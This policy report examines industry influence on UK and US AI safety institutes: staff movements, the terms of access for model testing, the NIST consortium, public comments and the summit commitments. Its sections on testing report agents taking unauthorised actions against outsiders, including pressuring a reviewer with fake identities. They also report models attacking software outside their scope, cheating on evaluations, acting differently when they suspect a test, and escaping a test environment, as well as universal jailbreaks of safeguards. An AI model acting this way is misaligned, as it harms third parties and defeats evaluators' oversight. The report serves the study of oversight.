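Cooling-off periods apply after an official leaves. British officials may need approval for an outside job, and the government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. DSIT publishes summaries of its advice for two senior civil service grades and for special advisers of equivalent rank. The technical specialist UK AISI appointed in 2024 was at Grade 7, below both grades, so these summaries would not show where someone in that post went next. A waiting period also starts too late to affect an official who is already hoping for a company job.

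### From government to the companies

The best-known British case is Matt Clifford's. He represented the prime minister in preparations for the Bletchley summit and joined UK AISI's advisory board in November 2023. The DSIT document *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* still listed him as a member in February 2025. He also wrote the government's AI action plan, advised then prime minister Keir Starmer on AI, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money.

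In 2026 Clifford announced that he was joining Anthropic full-time and would stay on as ARIA's chair. The Commons science committee called the new job a "global lobbying role" and saw a clear conflict of interest in his holding both positions. On 4 September its chair, Chi Onwurah, asked the minister for AI what checks officials had made and whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

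Clifford resigned from ARIA within days of announcing the Anthropic job, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. He agreed to stay until 6 November, with safeguards, while the government looked for a successor. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that Onwurah welcomed the resignation but still wanted to see the conflict assessments. Nothing in the case shows that Clifford favoured Anthropic while he advised the government. But selling shares could not have resolved this conflict, because it came from a job he took later.

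The American body has lost a leader to the same company. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic.

Nobody seems to have counted how many ordinary researchers have made this move. Some leave for other kinds of work. Wallich went to a non-profit, and Grosse-Holz went from UK AISI to the EU AI Office. The known cases are too few to show whether researchers usually or only occasionally go on to the companies.

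### The removal of Collin Burns

Burns had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before he became CAISI's director in April 2026. He started on a Monday, and the White House forced him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, and one said some senior White House figures had not known about his selection in advance.

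The administration was then in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had picked Chris Fall while Burns was still in the process of joining. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The two accounts differ on who made the decision, but they could be consistent on the timing, since a new director's first week may well count as part of joining.

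The account in which the White House asked Burns to leave has more support. In June, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* also reported that the White House had abruptly asked him to resign, and that some officials attributed the request to the feud with Anthropic. No official has publicly confirmed that reason.

According to Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. He lost the post despite making the kind of sacrifice that conflict-of-interest rules require. Recusal might have been a harder problem than the stock, because CAISI was assessing the risks of models such as Anthropic's Mythos at the time, and the one-year rule on former employers could have kept its director out of that work.

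The reported worry behind Burns's removal was about Anthropic, not OpenAI, so the removal does not show that the administration objected to company backgrounds in general. But a researcher thinking of following him would have to weigh the loss of equity against a post that might last less than a week.

### Informed sceptics or sympathetic officials

Former insiders know which tests are weak and which questions a company would rather avoid. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Irving said that the science of testing was not strong enough to rule out all risks from a model, and that some of the necessary experiments could only be done inside the companies. A tester without his background could have reached the same view, but might have found it harder to identify the missing experiments. UK AISI's testers were not lenient with OpenAI and Google, even though both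 had employed some of the institute's leaders.

The concern about cultural capture is that these leaders may share the companies' assumptions about which risks matter and which requests are reasonable. TIME found signs of deference at UK AISI. In 2023, British officials decided it was far more important to keep the developers friendly than to antagonise them and risk losing the access their tests relied on. Irving later said, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs."

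However, the officials reached that conclusion in the months after June 2023, when the department had only just begun to hire researchers. Leung arrived in October. Hogarth, who had invested in AI, was already chair, so industry influence is possible, but the hiring of many former company staff cannot explain the decision. Irving's explanation was that such relationships are hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". An academic or a career civil servant in his post would have the same reason to stay on good terms with the developers.

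The available evidence therefore suggests that deference comes more from dependence on access than from staff backgrounds. The jobs staff might take next are probably a greater risk than the ones they have left. A researcher earning £145,000 who could earn several times as much at a developer has a reason not to offend it, wherever they worked before. But a developer might well want to hire the tester who broke its safeguards, so the hope of a job could also encourage tough testing.

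A good test would be to compare how former company staff and their colleagues judge the same model. UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders cannot make that comparison.

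## Company control over models and engineering support in government testing

Former OpenAI staff at UK AISI may know where an OpenAI model is likely to be weak, but they can't start testing it until OpenAI gives them access. The EU can demand access by law, but in Britain and the United States the developer decides which version the testers get, how long they have it and how much of its internals they can examine.

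### What the agreements cover

UK AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. The American institute reached its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, that August. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. CAISI later renegotiated the American agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

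On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating developers to five. According to NIST, the agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, do research with the companies, and work in classified settings. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part. The stated aims include "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that gets a bad result can still release its model.

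CAISI's count of more than 40 completed evaluations comes from the same announcement, so most or all of them predate the three new agreements. NIST did not say how many of these evaluations took place before the model's release, so the total does not show how often CAISI had a chance to influence a release.

UK AISI signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. On the same day as CAISI's announcement, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards.

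### Which version, and for how long

A developer saves many versions of a model during training and keeps adjusting it until release, so each test covers one particular version. UK AISI's alignment tests in late 2025, for example, covered a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Testers depend on the developer to tell them how close a snapshot is to the released model.

Government testers often have little time with a company's model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three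 weeks or less can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, because they lack the time to design new tests or repeat those that went wrong.

A week is especially short for testing agents. UK AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of a fictional research company. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to complete it, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Testers can run many copies of a model at once, but five days leave room for only two such runs in a row. Zero Energy itself turned out to have a set-up mistake, and testers who find one after the first round get one more try.

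### How far inside the testers can see

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which combine what testers can do with a model and what the developer tells them about it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
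| AL2 | Grey-box: see some of the internal workings and retrain the model on the testers' own data | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: see and alter the internal workings in full | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

In this scheme, black-box access includes access to a model with its safeguards removed and to the model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. Both are useful. The reasoning, for example, can help testers tell a refusal from a real inability, and it may help them spot cheating, which UK AISI reported in July 2026 finding in all of its cyber capability evaluations. But testers with black-box access can only try inputs and see what comes out, and they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

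Grey-box access adds partial views of the model's internal calculations. White-box access lets testers examine those calculations in full and change them, which can reveal abilities or behaviour that no question would bring out. With either kind of access, testers can work through a controlled connection while the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, stay on the developer's servers.

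The information a company gives evaluators matters as much as their access to the model. The paper divides this information into four kinds: training data, the settings in which the model will run, the company's own test results, and its safety measures. At the minimal level, a developer might share its test results only as yes-or-no statements. For example, OpenAI once confirmed to METR, a private evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is better than nothing, but the evaluator has to take it on trust. With the full internal reports, an evaluator could check whether a low score came from a harmless model or a weak test.

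The levels are a proposal based on published work and discussions with experts. They give companies and governments a common vocabulary, but choosing a level requires judging how capable a model is before outside testing starts. At that point the developer knows the most about the model and also has the most to gain from a lower level.

### Engineering help and the safeguard tests

In September 2025 UK AISI described the work it and CAISI did with OpenAI and Anthropic on the safeguards of the companies' models. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, the companies supplied models, documents, internal tools and details of their safeguards. Some of this went beyond black-box access. The testers could see in real time how the safety filters responded, which helped them find more sophisticated weaknesses.

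The two government bodies attacked successive versions of the filters on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found several ways through, including universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting past a model's safeguards. In response, Anthropic changed the system's design and improved particular filters.

CAISI also found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used them to take control of a session and impersonate the user. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI found more than a dozen further vulnerabilities in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, using versions of the models that did not refuse harmful requests.

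These accounts come from the companies and their government partners, who had reasons to present the work as a success. But the accounts describe specific flaws and repairs, and outsiders would probably have found fewer flaws without the companies' help. By July 2026 UK AISI was also attacking some companies' internal monitors, which developers use to watch their own models.

In December 2025, the UK government reported that the time UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, although no system AISI tested was immune.

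A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 shows how this kind of cooperation can fall short. UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final safeguards worked.

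### Tests with safeguards switched off

Safeguard tests need the company's filters on, ideally exactly as they will be in the public release, while tests of a model's underlying capability usually need them off. Turning them off requires the developer's permission. Three of UK AISI's main results from 2026 relied on that permission, including a set of 122 runs in July, a test of GPT-6 Astra reported in September, and the Zero Energy results published in December.

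The institute's spring evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview may have done so as well, but UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* does not specify whether the safeguards were on or how long the testers had. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which UK AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

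With so few attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulation also had no active defenders, so UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. UK AISI reported that performance was still improving when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process in each run.

The July runs compared two simulated networks using seven models. UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, as described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it.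 The reviewer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The testers' choices contributed to this. Some task instructions were wrong and made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's intended scope. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, in a simulation that could not affect live systems. The model completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked such software after the testers made the limits in the instructions clearer. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, so the result is best read as a finding about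 what the model tends to do without them. It matters most to people who run the model that way, including OpenAI staff.

UK AISI designed Zero Energy to be much harder than the spring test, with stronger defences and no planted way in. It spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

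Internet access was off this time. The set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended, but no login details. The network had automated protection, but no people were responding to the attack. The results are strong evidence that the Astra models are much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at this kind of attack, but weaker evidence about an attack that starts from outside a real company's network.

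### What a clean result can prove

Those findings all concerned things that models did. It is much harder to show that a model does not do something, and limits on access matter most when testers try to show this.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs. The chance that 20 runs all pass without incident is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so 20 runs have only an 18% chance of revealing the problem. With 122 runs, the chance of revealing it rises to 71%.

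| True failure rate | 20 runs | 43 runs | 122 runs | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 4% | 11% | 26% |
| 1% | 18% | 35% | 71% | 95% |
| 5% | 64% | 89% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

UK AISI's 122 runs in July covered seven models, so no single model had enough runs for a 71% chance of revealing a failure that occurs 1% of the time. Mythos 5 had 43 runs, enough for a 35% chance. It failed in nine of them, or about a fifth. The only other bad run involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

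The other five models had no recorded failures in 44 runs, or about nine runs each. A model that fails 10% of the time would still have an almost 40% chance of completing nine runs without a failure. These results therefore do not show that the five models are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in one of 35 runs.

Testers need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 1% of runs. Those runs would cost nearly $130,000 at GPT-6 Astra's median of $429 for each successful run of Zero Energy, which UK AISI could afford. Time is the bigger problem, because fitting 300 runs of 42.6 hours into five days would require more than 100 copies of the model running at once. An unreleased model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer would have to provide that capacity.

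Deeper access can reduce the number of test runs needed. With grey-box access, testers may see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. If a dangerous answer depends on a single word with a 1% probability, they can read that probability directly instead of rerunning the model until the word appears. This helps less with agents, whose failures can build up over thousands of steps.

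The calculation also assumes that runs are independent and that the model behaves in tests as it would in real use. Neither assumption held up well in 2026. In July, one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so some of the bad runs were not independent. UK AISI also warned that GPT-6 Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. More runs would not solve this second problem, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass any number of tests.

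### When the model changes after the test

Suppose the testers plan 122 runs, but after 102 of them the developer replaces the snapshot with a retrained version, leaving time for only 20 more. If the retraining introduced the 1% failure, only those last 20 runs could reveal it, and the chance of detection falls from 71% to 18%. If the developer makes the change after testing ends, the chance is zero, but anyone could still truthfully say that the government ran 122 tests and found nothing.

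A late change can also remove a fault, in which case the testers' report warns about something that users will never meet.

How much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on what the developer changed. According to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the company had released the model with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber use. If only the safeguards changed, the Zero Energy result still describes what the underlying model can do, but not what an ordinary user can get from it. If OpenAI also trained the model further, its capabilities might have changed too, and only the company can tell the testers whether it did so.

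Testers could deal with much of this by repeating a small set of tests on the final version and publishing which version each result refers to. A short repeat would catch large changes, but not a new failure that occurs in only 1% of cases.

### Who sees the results, and when

NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements does not cover who may comment on a draft, or whether a developer can delay or block publication. These terms matter because a developer with the right to correct technical errors or remove dangerous details can use it to soften the conclusions. Without seeing the terms, outsiders can judge whether this happens only from what the government bodies publish.

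UK AISI has published findings that were awkward for developers. Its incident report named both models, and the institute was still working with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation when it published the report. In its own account, OpenAI stressed that the tests had used reduced safeguards and did not reflect ordinary use, a point UK AISI had also made in its report. But readers cannot tell from published findings what, if anything, a company persuaded the testers to leave out.

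Publication can also come late. UK AISI gave the prime minister the Zero Energy results before publishing them on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Early warning to the government is useful, but businesses that needed to strengthen their defences learned of the results after the model was on sale.

In July 2026, a month after the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, CAISI still co-authored one with UK AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had already released the model and planned to make its weights public within days. Anyone with the weights can examine the model's internals, remove its safeguards and test it for as long as they like. Governments therefore depend least on a developer once it has published the weights, but by then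 they can't prevent the release.

### Why companies limit access

Charnock and colleagues favour wider access, but they give reasons a company might restrict it. The most serious is security. An evaluator could leak information about the safeguards that would help an attacker, or misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Deep access might even allow someone to reconstruct parts of the model. Another reason is commercial, since evaluators who work with several developers could unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

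One reply is that other industries already manage similar risks. Companies can give auditors temporary accounts, limit their access to what they need, record what they do and have them read sensitive documents on site. Confidentiality agreements add a legal penalty for disclosure. In March 2026, CAISI also began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems without exposing confidential data, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Some tools for this are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use on large models.

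The July incident gave companies a better argument for caution. UK AISI's agents acted against outsiders between 25 and 28 July before its security team noticed, and the institute had no system designed to monitor the evaluation in real time. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, and no agent broke out of the secure test environment. The institute has since promised tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring. But the developers' own record that summer was no better, so keeping the tests inside the companies would not have made them safer. OpenAI's agents had broken out of an internal evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during the company's own tests.

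Company engineers also have to spend time setting up access for outside testers and answering their questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing that burden with standard terms and a dedicated contact person, which seems realistic for companies of this size.

Release schedules are harder to deal with, because better security and organisation don't shorten four weeks of testing, and a developer that waits may fall behind a competitor. The developer can avoid the delay by starting the tests earlier, but the testers then get a version that is less like the one it will release.

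## The US consortium, industry bodies and written comments

Companies can influence government testing before it begins, by helping to write the guidelines that define a good test. In the United States they do this mainly through a consortium run by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and through written comments to federal agencies.

### Who joined the consortium

On 2 November 2023 NIST invited organisations to join a consortium to support the new US AI Safety Institute. They had 75 days to send a letter of interest, and NIST wanted members who could contribute expertise, products, data and models. Jacob Taylor, a senior adviser at NIST, said at the time that the agency was responsible for helping industry understand how to manage the risks of AI products. More than 600 organisations responded, according to NIST, and the consortium had just over 200 members when it launched on 8 February 2024.

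Each member signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. The Commerce Department's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* lists the areas in which members would help develop guidelines: red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), capability evaluations, risk management, security, and watermarks for AI-generated content.

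The first member list, which NIST (2024) published at the launch, has 224 names once a duplicate is removed. NIST did not sort them by type, but most are easy to place:

| Type | Members | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 117 | 52% | OpenAI, Bank of America, Deere & Company |
| Non-profits, think tanks and professional societies | 52 | 23% | METR, RAND, Electronic Privacy Information Center |
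| Universities | 38 | 17% | Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Stanford |
| Industry associations and coalitions | 14 | 6% | Frontier Model Forum, Bank Policy Institute |
| Government bodies | 3 | 1% | State of California, State of Kansas |

The shares are approximate because some cases, such as non-profit hospitals and standards bodies, are borderline. Many of the companies, including one that sells seed to farmers, use AI rather than build it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon together made up less than 3% of the membership.

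The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' joint body, joined the consortium alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which founded it in 2023. It was still a member in October 2026. NIST's lists do not show what the Forum contributed, so its membership is evidence of access but not of influence.

Members were open about wanting a say in standards. In statements NIST collected at the launch, Amazon's general counsel said joining was one way to "help inform international standards in the interest of our customers". METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, hoped to advance the science of evaluation. These aims can coincide, but they may conflict if a scientifically sound test is expensive for Amazon.

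### What the members produced

The members first met in person on 7 December 2024, at the University of Maryland. By then there were more than 290 of them, working on generative AI risk management, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and model safety and security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes three pieces of work that members presented:

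- findings on a template that organisations could use to report voluntarily how they manage the risks in NIST's guidance on generative AI
- ways to improve tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology
- an assessment of how to protect models from deliberate misuse when companies offer them as a service

NIST does not credit any of this to particular members in its account, or say what they changed. The agency had promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", but FedScoop reported in May 2026 that the agency had not publicly shared records of the meetings, goals or accomplishments. That slightly overstates the gap, since the plenary account covers some of each. But an outsider would need the successive drafts and the name of whoever asked for each change to find out whether a company had weakened a guideline.

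### The NIST AI Consortium

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a broader purpose. The notice from NIST (2026) cites President Trump's 2025 order on removing barriers to American AI leadership, and his administration's AI Action Plan. The consortium now concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption, and one of its aims is to promote the use of American AI. NIST set up six task groups:

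| Task group | Work |
|---|---|
| Zero drafts | Early drafts of standards for testing AI systems |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | Gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation |
| BENGAL | Misinformation, data leaks, faulty reasoning and attacks on language models, with the intelligence agencies' research arm |
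| Documentation cards | Templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Shared methods for measuring these risks, restarted from the old consortium |

Companies can shape a zero draft at two stages. Consortium members help write the draft, and NIST then submits it to a standards process that the private sector leads. A company that loses an argument in the consortium can raise it again in the standards process.

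NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests little had happened for some time. The member list for October 2026 has about 190 names, roughly a hundred fewer than at the plenary. Companies still make up about half of the list. Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI are among the new members. The AFL-CIO's technology institute, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Hugging Face are no longer listed.

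NIST gives no reasons for these changes. Existing members had to sign an amended agreement, so some of the missing organisations may have refused to sign and others may not have finished the paperwork. Not all critics left. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, is on the new list. Crouse (2024), in *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*, thought it interesting that the institute was missing from the original one.

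The amended agreement also restricts what members can say in public. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, they may only use one approved description of their involvement and repost NIST's own announcements. They must send NIST drafts of any opinion articles for clearance. These rules stop companies from using membership to advertise their products, but also make it difficult for a member to tell the public that a developer is steering a task group.

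### Whether a large membership dilutes company influence

The case for a broad consortium is that developers have to make their arguments in front of people who can contradict them. METR and Apollo Research, which both test frontier models, have been members from the start. Universities and civil rights groups can raise risks that a developer would not think of or would prefer to leave out. The consortium has more than 200 members, six of them large developers, so no single company could push a guideline through by numbers alone.

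But membership numbers matter less if most members rarely take part. A company that can spare 30 people could put five in every task group, while a non-profit with three researchers would have to choose its groups carefully. The rules also create paperwork, which a large company has lawyers to handle. Members must name every participant in their agreement with NIST, including people who only help informally, and new staff cannot take part until NIST has completed an amendment.

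Small members can still contribute a lot. Civic Hacker, a small software firm, said in 2024 that it was supplying staff, software, prototypes and technical memos. The member lists do not show who works in which group, so it is unclear from them how common such contributions are.

Whether a broad membership keeps any one company from dominating probably depends on the subject. It should do so for work such as dataset documentation, because hundreds of organisations know what a useful template looks like. But very few know how a frontier model behaves with its safeguards off. In a group on chemical and biological risks, independent testers therefore matter much more than the total number of members, since a bank or a retailer can't check a developer's claims.

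### What companies put in written comments

Public comments are easier to study than consortium meetings, because anyone can send one and agencies publish most of them. An agency may ask for comments on a proposed rule, or for information before it has proposed anything. Each request has its own file, called a docket.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 comments on AI from 40 federal dockets at ten agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. The dockets had drawn 13,698 comments, but the researchers dropped those shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with supplementary attachments and copies from mass campaigns. One of the paper's tables lists only 26 dockets for the same 2,664 comments, so the number of dockets is slightly unclear.

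The researchers marked the citations in 101 comments by hand, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract citations from the whole set. When they checked the model against their own markings, about four-fifths of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the ones they had marked. Of the 26,540 citations they classified, about 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government sources and 6% to legal sources.

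Long comments naturally contain more citations, so the researchers used a statistical model to compare comments of equal length. The model also allowed for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented more than once. For a comment of typical length, its estimates work out as follows:

| Commenter | Expected citations | Compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.62 times |
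| Businesses | 4.0 | – |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.67 times |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 2.15 times |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 | 2.32 times |
| Universities | 9.6 | 2.40 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Compared with businesses, universities cited about eight times as many research articles, and trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations divide the work, with the associations making the legal arguments. If so, looking at businesses alone understates the evidence industry supplies.

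The paper also claims that businesses cited significantly less of every type of evidence than other organisations. Its detailed results support this only for the comparison with civil society. Universities clearly cited more research articles than businesses did, but the differences in how often the two cited websites, government sources and legal sources could be due to chance.

The researchers expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as food companies had done in an earlier study of public health consultations. They found no reliable difference between types of commenter. Of all self-citations, 55% came from 38 commenters: 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade bodies.

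When businesses cited their own research papers, 64% of those papers were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. The business figure rests on only 117 self-citations, and preprints are normal in AI research. They made up 42% of all research citations, with no clear difference between types of commenter. The paper's discussion says that businesses cite their own research most often, but its table shows that universities wrote 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses.

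Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. Their results count against a simple version of this idea, in which companies overwhelm officials with references. But comparing comments of equal length does not account for how much material companies send, and businesses were the largest group in the dataset.

Citations are also a poor measure of what a developer knows. If a company tells an agency that its safeguards stopped nearly every attack in an internal test, there may be no published source to cite. That claim could influence an official more than ten journal citations, and the official would have no way to check it. A low citation count is therefore equally consistent with a company having little to say and with it disclosing selectively.

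The study did not examine why commenters cited a source or how the citations affected officials. Many of the dockets have not produced a regulation, so there is often no final rule to compare with the comments. The study also leaves out private meetings, where a company can explain its position without putting anything in the docket.

Research on other federal rules is mixed on how much comments matter. Tran and colleagues review several studies that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also review Alexander Love's analysis of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that when agencies referred to comments, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments they had rejected, especially from well-resourced groups, to help the rule survive a legal challenge, so the explanation of a final rule may name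 a company because the agency rejected its comment.

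## Companies in the AI summits and the International AI Safety Report

Agencies can draw on what AI companies know by inviting written comments on a proposal. In July 2023 the White House tried another way, asking companies for public promises and leaving them to work out most of the detail. The international AI summits that followed did much the same.

### The White House commitments

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI met President Biden and Vice President Harris in May 2023. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from those four companies and from Amazon, Inflection and Meta. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the White House fact sheet, which lists eight commitments. The companies promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect their model weights, and help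 outsiders find and report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated content, publicly report their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

The administration consulted 20 other governments about the commitments and said it would follow them with an executive order and legislation. But *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody created a way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments. The July version also covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company could sign without changing the products it was selling.

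Eight more companies signed in September 2023, when the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each signatory's own best. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

### Bletchley Park

Before the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. It also issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide to what such policies might contain. In the guide, the government acknowledged that some of the measures might prove infeasible or undesirable, and left the companies and other researchers to develop them further.

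At the summit, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give UK AISI that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The pre-release testing that UK AISI had announced in February may have been of the fourth developer's models. Asked when it would push for mandatory commitments, the science department told Computer Weekly that the agreements companies had just reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

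### What companies signed in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the opening of the Seoul summit. The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, though Chinese developers have also made commitments in China.

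The text repeats all eight White House promises and adds a larger one, that each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, explaining how it would handle severe risks from its models. Some developers already had such frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first to September 2023. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the commitments as a way to spread practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". Governments were asking the rest of the industry to adopt a practice that a few leading developers had devised for themselves.

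At the centre of a framework are its thresholds, the points at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), puts real duties on the companies but leaves most of the important judgements to them:

| Subject | What a company must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Set them, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable risk | How high they are, and whether they measure capability, risk or something else |
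| Outside input | Seek input on thresholds from "trusted actors" | Whom to trust, and whether consulting its home government is appropriate |
| Crossing a threshold | Hold back the model if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold | Whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough |
| Openness | Publish how it is carrying out the commitments | What to withhold as dangerous or commercially sensitive |

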